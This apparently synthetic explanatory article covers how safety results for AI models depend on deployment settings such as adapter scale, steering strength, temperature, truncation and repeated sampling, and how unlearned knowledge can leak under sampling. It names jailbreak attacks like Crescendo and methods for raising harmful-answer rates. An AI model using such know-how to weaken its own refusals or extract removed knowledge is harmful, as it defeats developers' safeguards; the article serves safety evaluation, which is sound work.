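# How safety results for AI models depend on settings chosen at deployment

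## Deployment settings and why safety results depend on them

A safety intervention is any change to an AI model, or to how it runs, that is meant to make harmful output rarer. Developers may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, delete knowledge from it, or attach small add-ons that shift its behaviour. They usually report the effect as one figure, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. They measure that figure under particular settings, which the deployer (the party that runs the model for users) can often change.

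One example is a safety adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains separately and adds to a finished model. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained adapters on synthetic stories and advice that follow the principles Anthropic has published for its Claude models. They added the adapters to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and tested it with multi-turn jailbreaks, which are conversations that start innocently and work up to a harmful request. Crescendo, one of these attacks, succeeded 99.2% of the time against the undefended model. With the best adapters, the share of multi-turn attacks that failed rose by about 30 percentage points.

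That result holds at scale 1, the strength at which the adapter was trained. At that scale, one type of adapter also lowered the model's pass rate on a coding benchmark by 19 to 22 points, from 45.8%. A deployer whose customers write code therefore has a good reason to run the adapter at 0.5 instead. The 30-point figure doesn't show how much protection would remain, since half the strength need not give half the effect. Lowet and Kurzeja tested scales of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and found that defence and willingness to answer harmless questions trade off smoothly, so this deployer can consult their results. If the supplier had tested only scale 1, the deployer would have no measurement of the protection at 0.5.

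### The settings

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It scores every candidate token, then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. Temperature sets how random the draw is. Higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p and top-k limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability, and top-k keeps a chosen number of them. The deployer also decides how many answers to generate for the same prompt.

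Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much they write. Some open models only let users turn reasoning on or off, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels, from low to max.

Most image generators start from random noise and clean it up over a series of steps. The step count is the number of steps, and the guidance scale sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt. Some systems also add safety guidance, which steers the picture away from content such as nudity or gore and has its own strength setting.

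Two more settings, steering strength and adapter scaling, change the model's internal computation. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, to push its behaviour in some direction, for instance towards refusing. Steering strength is the multiplier on that vector. Adapter scaling is the multiplier on an adapter's weights. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation defines 0 as the base model alone and 1 as the full adapter, and software generally accepts values above 1. The blending weight is a similar setting for mixing the token scores of an unprotected model with those of a safety-trained one.

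Not every deployer can change all of these settings. According to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that developers can no longer turn off that model's thinking, though they can still set its effort, which defaults to medium. In the Claude apps, Anthropic lets the end user choose the effort level. Someone who downloads an open model can change every setting.

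People also change settings without meaning to. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, reports that one coding tool, OpenCode, sets reasoning effort to medium for GPT models, while another, Pi, leaves it unset, so the server's default applies. A company that switches from one tool to the other may change its model's reasoning effort without knowing it.

Deployers can also choose the wrong setting by mistake. vLLM, a widely used piece of serving software, lets each request set its own adapter scale, with a default of 1.0. vLLM's *LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation) Guide* describes what happens when a user of one video adapter enters a number that already includes the adapter's built-in scaling factor. The software applies the factor twice, so the adapter runs at a sixteenth of its intended strength and the output is blurred. A blurred video is easy to notice, but a safety adapter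 at a sixteenth of its strength would probably leave the text just as fluent, and the deployer would discover the mistake only when somebody asked for something harmful.

### Safety and utility at an operating point

An operating point is one complete choice of settings. For instance, an older example in Hugging Face's documentation generates an image with 25 steps, a guidance scale of 7.5 and an adapter scale of 0.5. Changing any of these three numbers gives a different operating point.

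In this section, k is an operating point, S(k) is the safety measured there, and U(k) is the usefulness, or utility, measured there. Higher is better for both, so a paper that reports 5% unsafe answers has an S of 95%. A published safety figure is S at one k. It describes the model only at that operating point, just as a fuel consumption figure measured at 50 miles an hour describes a car only at that speed.

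S also depends on how safety is tested. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) define the unsafe rate as a quantity that varies with the judge, the prompts, the inference mode (thinking on or off) and the decoding settings. The last two are part of k, while the judge and prompts are part of the test. A comparison between two operating points has to use the same judge and prompts, because otherwise a difference in the unsafe rate could come from the test rather than the model's behaviour.

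Careful researchers often hold the settings fixed instead. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) covers 15 models and keeps each one's sampling parameters constant across the benchmark's conditions, so that decoding cannot explain the differences. This design is right for the study's question, but the closed models without a recommended configuration ran at temperature zero, so a deployer who serves one of them at temperature 1 is using a temperature the study did not test. Even a sweep, which measures the same outcomes at many operating points, usually varies only one setting. Lowet and Kurzeja varied the adapter scale, but they ran all their jailbreak tests on Qwen3.5-4B at the vendor's recommended temperature of 0.7, with thinking off.

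### The intervention's own settings and ordinary settings

Some deployment settings are part of a safety intervention, such as the strength of a steering vector that pushes towards refusal, the scale of a safety adapter, or the strength of safety guidance. Setting any of these to zero turns the intervention off and restores the original model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) always includes zero among the candidate steering strengths, so its search can end with an unsteered model if every other strength does too much damage.

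Some blending weights run in the opposite direction, with lower values giving the safety component more influence. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a weight of 1 uses the base model alone and 0 uses the safety adapter's output alone. The base model, Zephyr-7B, had no explicit safety training. It scored 0.58 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that rates how much real help a model gives with harmful requests, where lower is safer. The safest version with an adapter scored 0.04 at a weight of 0. Almost all of the safety effect therefore depends on the weight the deployer sets, and a deployer who chose 0 to turn the adapter off would apply it fully instead.

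In other systems, the intervention is built into the weights and can't be adjusted at deployment. Examples are refusal training and unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Settings that exist for other reasons, such as temperature, prompt guidance, step count and reasoning effort, can still change how much the intervention affects the model's outputs. Latif and colleagues turned thinking on and off in Qwen3 models without changing their weights. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% with thinking on.

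Ordinary settings are easier to overlook than safety settings. Someone who turns a safety adapter down to 0.5 knows that the change involves a safety adapter, but someone who switches on thinking to get better answers to maths problems can't tell from the setting's name that it can also weaken refusals.

The same setting can fall on either side, depending on what the deployer uses it for. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines how steering towards traits with no obvious link to safety affects the success rate of jailbreaks. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreaks succeed more often. More surprisingly, steering towards a willingness to coordinate with other AIs made them succeed less often. So a deployer who steers a model to sound warmer is using steering strength as an ordinary setting, but may still change S.

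### Why utility has to stand beside safety

Any setting that breaks a model will raise some safety scores, because a model that outputs gibberish does no harm. A sweep that records only the safety score S will therefore make the broken model look safer, even though it is useless.

A model's harm score can fall because its writing has got worse. When Latif and colleagues raised the temperature of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to 1.6, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled, according to the benchmark's own judge, dropped from 14.7% under greedy decoding to zero because the text had become incoherent. Their main judge, a different model reading answers to the same prompts, marked 5.7% of the answers unsafe, up from 3.9%, so the direction of the change depended on the judge. Krishna and colleagues had the same problem with an early adapter. Its low StrongREJECT score came partly from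 poor writing, because the benchmark gives low marks to useless answers.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers measure it with prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Lowet and Kurzeja used two sets of such prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, and counted a full refusal as 1 and a partial one as 0.5. At scale 1, their adapters increased over-refusal by an average of 10 to 18 percentage points. How much over-refusal can increase depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The undefended model refused 5% of XSTest prompts but already refused 76.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so no defence could add more than about 24 points on OR-Bench-Hard.

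Coherence is whether the output reads as a connected, sensible answer, and usually another model grades it. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when researchers asked for the same traits in the prompt. Some researchers use coherence to limit steering strength. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses the highest strength that keeps incoherent answers at or below 10%.

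When a model is steered toward harmful behavior, a low count of harmful answers can mean either that the steering had little effect or that it was strong enough to break the model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies vectors that make Qwen3.5-27B misbehave, and counts the answers to 313 harmful prompts that are both harmful and coherent. The count is low when the steering is weak because the model's behavior has barely changed. It is also low at strength 5, but there the output had degenerated into text such as repeated markers, and only 4 of the 313 answers passed the coherence threshold.

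An evaluation needs both measures, because a model can refuse every request coherently or produce gibberish without refusing anything. Even together, they don't cover everything a deployer cares about, such as the coding ability lost in the opening example, so U(k) in a real evaluation is normally several numbers.

### Two interventions that swap places

Interventions can lose safety at different rates as their settings change, so a single published figure for each may not rank them correctly. This table uses invented numbers for two safety adapters, A and B, on the same model. S is the percentage of harmful requests that get no real help, and U is the percentage of ordinary tasks that the model completes properly.

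| Adapter scale (invented data) | S, adapter A | U, adapter A | S, adapter B | U, adapter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 88 | 71 | 86 |
| 1 | 90 | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| 1.5 | 97 | 41 | 86 | 80 |

At scale 0 both adapters are off, so their rows agree. A paper that tested only scale 1 would report that A is 8 points safer and slightly more useful, and a deployer would reasonably pick A. If they then run it at 0.5, the model gives no real help with 52% of harmful requests, whereas B would have reached 71% with utility 2 points lower. Most of A's safety gain comes between 0.5 and 1, while most of B's comes at lower scales. At 1.5, adapter A has the highest safety score in the table but is close to worthless, because the model fails at more than half of its ordinary tasks.

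Lowet and Kurzeja tested a steering method that adjusts its strength for each token. It beat simple refusal steering on multi-turn attacks only at strengths of 1 and above, where it also refused more harmless requests. Their adapter made of added weights beat refusal steering at every strength they tried.

The study ran refusal steering at strengths of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, and its own methods at 0.5 to 1.25. A strength of 0.5 means something different for each method, so comparing methods at equal strengths would have been meaningless. Instead, the study plotted defence on one axis and compliance with harmless requests on the other, drew one curve per method, and compared the curves. The best achievable combinations of safety and usefulness on such a plot form a safety-utility frontier.

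## Sampling temperature and refusals

Lowet and Kurzeja measured every point on those curves at a single temperature. But the probability of a refusal depends on the temperature, because a model draws the words of a refusal at random, like any other words. Deployers choose a temperature to suit the job, perhaps near zero for pulling figures out of invoices and above 1 for fiction, and they may not think of it as a safety setting.

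### How temperature changes the odds of a refusal

At each step a language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score, zᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with the temperature T as a divisor:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum over all tokens is the same for each token, so it cancels in the ratio of any two probabilities, which is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T). If one token is R times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is R^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T, so changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. At temperature 2 the ratio is √R, and at 0.5 it is R². As T approaches zero, the odds in favour of the top token grow without limit, which gives greedy decoding.

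Suppose a model's response to a harmful request can start with only two tokens: "Sorry", which opens a refusal, and "Sure", which opens an answer. At temperature 1 the probability of "Sorry" is 0.99, so the odds of a refusal are 99 to 1. At temperature 2 the odds fall to √99 to 1, or about 9.95 to 1, and the probability of "Sorry" falls to 9.95 / 10.95, or about 0.909. The chance of an answer therefore rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11.

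The effect reverses when the model is more likely to answer than refuse. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.1 at temperature 1, its odds are 1 to 9. At temperature 2, the odds become 1 to 3, and the chance of a refusal rises to 0.25. A higher temperature therefore makes refusals less common on prompts that the model usually refuses and more common on prompts that it usually answers.

Refusals can be worded in many ways, but the first few tokens determine much of the response. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful prompts from one benchmark under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I".

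### Truncation

A real vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, and nearly all of them would be nonsense at any given point. Suppose the best token has a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1, and 100,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally, so each has a probability of 0.00000001. Temperature 2 replaces each probability with its square root, and the softmax then rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the best token stays near 1, while each nonsense token rises to 0.0001 and together they total 10, so the model draws a nonsense token about ten times out of eleven.

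Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw, but some methods work better than others at high temperatures. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, top-p at 0.9 would keep about 89,000 of the nonsense tokens in this example to reach 90% of the total probability. Min-p keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, it would remove all the nonsense tokens.

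Howard and colleagues ran into this problem with Llama 3.1 8B, whose only default setting is top-p 0.9. Their detector flagged 70.5% of its outputs as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. The text stayed readable when they switched that model to p-less sampling, which adjusts its cutoff to how spread out the probabilities are.

This improvement in quality matters for safety because a model that fails to refuse a harmful request at temperature 2 can give a coherent answer with good truncation, rather than mostly gibberish.

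Truncation can also protect a refusal, but the protection can disappear at higher temperatures. In the two-token example, "Sure" is about a hundredth as likely as "Sorry" at temperature 1, so min-p at 0.1 removes it and the refusal is certain. At temperature 2, "Sure" is 0.1005 times as likely as "Sorry", just above the cutoff, so min-p keeps it. Its chance of being sampled is then 1 in 11, the same as without truncation. A deployer who tested this model at 1.0, 1.5 and 1.9 would see no failures and could easily conclude that 2.0 was also safe.

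### Individual prompts between temperatures 0 and 1

Most deployers stay at or below a temperature of 1. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested that range on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds at each temperature. A seed fixes the random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new answer. Each model therefore gave 20 answers per request, for a total of 70,080 across the four models. A separate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

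Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its answers that carry the most common label. A prompt refused all 20 times has an index of 1. One request for copyrighted material got 11 partial answers, 7 full ones and 2 refusals, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. The lowest possible value is about a third. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, and says it flips if its answers carry more than one label.

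Across all 20 answers, between 18.4% and 27.7% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. The next table shows each temperature separately, so each figure is based on five answers per prompt.

| Prompts that flipped across five seeds | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| T = 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| T = 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
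| T = 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The flip rate kept rising with temperature for three of the models, but barely changed above 0.3 for Qwen 3 8B. The stability index changed much less than the flip rate, falling from an average of 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at 1.0. Larsen measured the effect size with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and found a value of 0.038. The effect is statistically clear with this many prompts, but small, because the models gave most prompts the same label every time.

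The flips in the first row are unexpected, because greedy decoding involves no random draw. Part of the explanation is hardware. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle encoded prompts, attributes the variation between its own greedy runs to batching. When a chip processes several requests together, the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch, so the rounding errors differ slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then changes too. In Larsen's greedy runs, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of prompts.

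The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also adds noise. Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1.0. He picked out 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 had given five identical greedy answers, and found that the judge had labelled those answers inconsistently for nine of them. At least nine of that model's 81 greedy flips therefore came from the judge. The true number is probably higher, because this check detects inconsistent labels only when the answers match exactly. The same check on Llama 3.1 8B found one inconsistent case among 643 prompts.

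Many flips are also fairly mild. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so fewer than half of the flipping prompts produced both full compliance and a safer answer. Copyright requests were by far the least stable group, with 89.3% of them below the 0.8 threshold, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models answer inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

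The full compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Judged by that number alone, 1.0 would be the safest setting in the study. Larsen suspects that the answers had simply become less coherent, which is plausible, since these runs used no truncation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) avoids rewarding incoherence by counting any answer as a failure unless it is both safe and coherent, but this gives a garbled answer the same weight as a harmful one.

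Larsen also worked out how many answers per prompt an evaluator needs, using Llama 3.1 8B. A single answer matched the majority label of all five seeds for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0, but only 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. For agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends:

- one answer per prompt with greedy decoding
- three at a temperature of 0.3
- all five at 0.7 or 1.0, where three reach only about 95%
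- ten when the evaluator pools answers from different temperatures.

The third recommendation has two weaknesses. The study takes the majority label from the same five answers it tests, so the two always agree, and this comparison can't show that five answers are enough at temperature 1.0. The recommendation also covers only the majority label, so a prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in ten counts as safe. Detecting such prompts requires a worst-of-k rate, the chance that at least one of k answers is harmful.

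### Why the average can stay still

An older test seems to suggest otherwise. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 440 unsafe instructions across 44 topics, normally at a temperature of 0.7. To check that choice, Xie and colleagues reran six models with greedy decoding. The share of instructions that each model fulfilled changed by between −3 and +5 percentage points. Llama-3-70B, the largest of the six, went from 35% to 36%. The biggest change was in Vicuna-7B, which fulfilled more requests under greedy decoding. Xie and colleagues concluded that switching between a temperature of 0.7 and greedy decoding had no significant effect on refusal.

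Latif and colleagues got a similar result in 2026 with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench's prompts stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% at temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Two runs with greedy decoding (temperature 0) gave 3.9% and 3.0%, so raising the temperature to 1.0 changed the result no more than repeating the same test did. At 1.0, replacing top-p with top-k or min-p also made little difference.

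These results are compatible with Larsen's, because the average refusal rate can stay the same while the refusal probabilities on individual prompts change. In the two-token model, suppose the refusal opening has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1 on 65 of 100 harmful prompts, and a probability of 0.1 on the other 35. The expected number of refusals is 64.35 + 3.5, or about 68. At temperature 2 it is 59.1 + 8.75, also about 68. A benchmark would show no change, but the expected number of answers to the 65 prompts that the model had reliably refused would rise from 0.65 to 5.9.

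Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested two older Llama 2 chat models, taking 49 samples for each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 decoding configurations. The average rate of harmful answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts spread out. Many prompts became less likely to get a harmful answer, while others that had almost never produced one began to do so occasionally.

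Researchers reported as early as 2023 that changing decoding settings alone could weaken a model's safety behaviour, as Xie and colleagues note. Chouldechova and colleagues partly contradict that report. In their data, the effect is large when each prompt is sampled many times and counts as a failure if any sample fails, but most settings make little difference with one sample per prompt.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, repeating greedy runs with the same settings changed between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out in the averages.

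An average measured at a temperature of 0.7 is therefore a reasonable guide to the average at 0 or 1.0, at least for plainly worded requests to models like these, but it may not be for disguised requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a method for training reasoning models to decide whether a request is safe before they start to reason. Two models trained this way, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, produced markedly more harmful output on a benchmark of jailbreak prompts once the temperature passed 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects.

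The softmax formula suggests one reason. If a refusal's opening has a 99% probability at temperature 1, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 increases the chance of sampling a different opening from 0.3% to 1%. If the probability is only 80% at temperature 1, the same change increases that chance from 15% to 20%. A disguised request probably makes the refusal opening less likely, so the same change in temperature causes more failures. Reasoning models also sample a long stretch of text before they answer, which gives randomness more chances to affect the outcome.

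### Temperatures above 1, and larger models

Average results also start to change at temperatures above 1. When Latif and colleagues raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, the share of responses their main judge rated unsafe more than doubled, from 3.4% to 8.3% on SORRY-Bench and from 6.0% to 14.1% on a second benchmark. But when SORRY-Bench's own judge was used, the share of requests rated as fulfilled fell from 15.6% to 5.7%. They used top-p 0.9, the kind of truncation that failed with Llama 3.1, so some of the text had probably started to become incoherent, and the two judges may have scored that text differently.

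Howard and colleagues measured gibberish separately from the loss of refusals. They ran seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, and took ten samples per prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and an automatic detector flagged gibberish. On 50 answers that people also labelled, the vote matched the human majority 45 times.

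The main measure, greedy-refusal preservation, is the share of sampled answers that are still coherent refusals, counting only prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. The table shows results for the largest of the three prompt sets, 2,000 plainly worded prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset.

| Greedy refusals preserved, ordinary sampling | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
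| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2% | 92.2% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.5% | 92.8% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96.7% | 94.9% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 94.0% | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 97.3% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | 97.5% | 92.1% |

Preservation captures only lost refusals, because it excludes prompts that a model answers under greedy decoding but refuses when sampled. Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.7% of its greedy refusals at temperature 2, but its refusal rate on the harmful prompts in this set fell only from 75.6% to 73.2%, because sampling also turned some greedy answers into refusals. Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate fell further, from 88.3% to 78.7%. Some of that drop may be due to gibberish, which made up as much as 7% of the model's output on part of this set.

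High temperatures also change how models word their refusals. Howard and colleagues sampled answers to the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, 72.5% of the answers opened with a recognised refusal phrase, compared with 47.3% at temperature 2. The judges still counted 95.6% of the answers as refusals at temperature 1 and 92.5% at temperature 2. A benchmark that looks for stock phrases would have shown a fall of about 25 points instead of the roughly 3 points the judges found.

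The largest model in the table did worst at temperature 2 and the second largest did best, so size doesn't explain the pattern. The models also ran with different truncation settings, so they are hard to compare.

There is little evidence for larger models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests how 18 frontier models respond to biological research prompts, with five trials per prompt, but only at a temperature of 0.7. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) runs each open model at its recommended settings, with temperatures of 0.6 for the thinking version of Qwen3-Next-80B, 0.7 for the version that answers directly, and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B. Its results are useful to a deployer who keeps the defaults, but when two models run at different temperatures, a difference in their results could come from the models or the temperatures.

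### Refusal-gated decoding

A deployer who wants varied text may still need a high temperature. Howard and colleagues designed refusal-gated decoding so that such a deployer can keep the refusals the model would give at temperature zero. The simplest way to do this is to generate a complete greedy answer first, return it if it is a refusal, and otherwise start again at the high temperature. That nearly doubles the waiting time for every prompt that the model doesn't refuse. The gated version stops the greedy answer as soon as it stops looking like a refusal:

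1. The software processes the prompt and keeps the result in memory, so that it can start from the same point twice.
2. It begins a greedy answer and compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. The text passes if it could still grow into one of them, as "I" could, or if it already begins with one, as "I cannot help" does.
3. If the text no longer fits any opening, for example because it reads "I think", the software discards it. It then goes back to the end of the prompt and samples a normal answer at the deployer's chosen temperature.
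4. If the text still fits when the answer ends or reaches the length limit, the software returns that greedy answer to the user.

Step 3 discards the greedy text, so prompts that pass the gate get answers with exactly the same probabilities as they would without the gate.

The list combines common refusal phrases with openings learned from each model's own refusals. Howard and colleagues accepted a learned opening only if at least 98% of the training answers that began with it were refusals. This added 2 to 20 openings per model.

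At temperature 2, the gate raised the share of greedy refusals that were preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%, averaged over the seven models and three prompt sets. The median wait for prompts that the model doesn't refuse grew by 2.2% to 4.3%. A second version predicts from the model's activations whether a refusal is coming and often skips the greedy text, which cuts the extra wait to at most 0.5%. The gate helps more when the same prompt is tried many times. Over ten samples, the share of greedily refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal ranged from 14.5% to 38.2% across models with ordinary sampling, and from 1.5% to 11.9% with the gate.

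Howard and colleagues also tried separate classifiers that detected harmful prompts and sent them to greedy decoding. Two of these preserved about as many refusals as the gate, but they also flagged many prompts that the model would answer. In the worst case, a classifier sent 77% of such prompts from one benchmark to greedy decoding, which removes the variety that the deployer raised the temperature to get.

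The gate misses refusals that begin in an unusual way. Qwen2.5-7B often deflects or pushes back without a stock phrase, and the gate missed about a fifth of the model's refusals under greedy decoding. The model still refused most of those prompts when it sampled an answer, so the final loss was 4.3%.

A more basic limit is that the gate can't protect against harmful prompts that the model already answers under greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts under greedy decoding and 75.7% with the gate at temperature 2, so it still failed to refuse roughly a quarter of them. The gate also preserves refusals of harmless prompts. On the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, another of the three sets, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% at temperature 2 without the gate and 68.5% with it, the largest such drop in the study.

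A deployer has to change what the model says to make it refuse more often than it does under greedy decoding. Howard and colleagues compared the gate with SafeDecoding, an earlier method that uses a safety-trained model to steer the first few tokens of each answer. With SafeDecoding, Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2 refused 93.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. But it answered only 33.9% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, compared with 86.4% with the gate.

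## Repeated sampling and unlearned knowledge

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model by changing its weights, whereas a refusal only withholds an answer the model could still give. Developers use unlearning on private data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge, and researchers call the material to be removed the forget set. Ideally, the model would afterwards behave as if it had never trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that material would achieve this, but it costs too much for a large model, so most methods adjust the finished model. Most tests of how much the model still reveals use greedy decoding, although most deployers use sampling.

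### How researchers test unlearning

To test unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors, had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on these. Because the authors don't exist, the models can't have learned about them anywhere else. An unlearning method then has to remove a model's knowledge of up to 20 of the authors and keep the rest. The main test of the model's answers compares its greedy answer with the true one using ROUGE, a score for word overlap. TOFU also measures the probability that the model gives to correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't rely on greedy decoding alone.

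*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text for models to forget, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A model's score is the share of questions on which it gives the correct option the highest probability. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten everything should score about 25%, the chance level given in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025).

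Greedy decoding is attractive for testing unlearning because it needs only one answer per question and gives nearly the same result each time, which makes methods easy to compare.

### How an answer can survive greedy decoding

When sampled, a model can be quite likely to produce a text that it never produces under greedy decoding. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. Under greedy decoding, it reproduced the next 36 tokens exactly. The model ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding selected a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the passage. Given the correct preceding text, however, the model ranked every later token of the passage first. With top-k 40 at temperature 1, it had a 16.2% chance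 of producing the whole passage, which was higher than its chance of producing the greedy output.

Pythia had not been through unlearning, but unlearning can leave a model in the same state if it makes the first token of an answer only the second most likely and barely affects the later tokens. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a news question about the cost of a driving test in Northern Ireland, for which 500 answers were sampled from an unlearned model. After a pound sign, the model gave a probability of about 18% to the "4" that begins the true price, £45.50. After "£45.5", it gave the final "0" a probability of about 86%. These figures are averages from only two answers that leaked the price, so their exact values are unreliable.

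If those two were the only leaks among the 500 answers, the leak rate was 0.4%. Even at that rate, a user who asked the question 128 times would have about a 40% chance of seeing the price at least once.

### Estimating the worst-of-k rate

If each sampled answer leaks with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in k samples (the worst-of-k rate here) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the Pythia example, 17 attempts are enough for a 95% chance of getting the passage.

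For one fixed text, an evaluator can find p exactly by running the model over the text once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This calculation misses answers with slightly different wording. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduced exactly with probability 14.3%. Adding the probabilities of two near-copies raised the total to 35.8%. A fact about a person can be worded in far more ways, so testing whether a model has unlearned it usually requires sampling.

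The standard estimator comes from a paper on programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wanted to know how often at least one of k attempts at a programming problem would work. Their method, applied to leaks, is to draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c answers that leak, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k answers that contain no leak.

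Suppose an evaluator draws 200 answers and 2 of them (1%) leak. For k = 64, a batch of 64 of these answers contains no leak only if both leaking answers are among the 136 left out. The probability of this is (136/200) × (135/199), or about 0.46, so the estimated worst-of-64 rate is about 0.54.

Putting 1% into the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 0.47 instead. That would be correct if the true rate were 1%, but the evaluator has only an observed rate, which varies from run to run. If the true rate is 1%, the simpler formula averages about 0.42 over many runs of 200 answers, which is too low. Chen and colleagues' estimator averages the correct 0.47, although a single run can be far off. A run with one leak gives 0.32, and a run with three gives 0.69.

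An evaluator could instead draw one batch of 64 answers and record whether anything leaked. This is also right on average, but much noisier, because each question scores either 0 or 1. In this example the standard deviation is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the estimator. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the estimator's variance is never higher. The result from a single batch depends on which 64 of the 200 answers it contains, and the estimator removes this variation by averaging over every possible batch.

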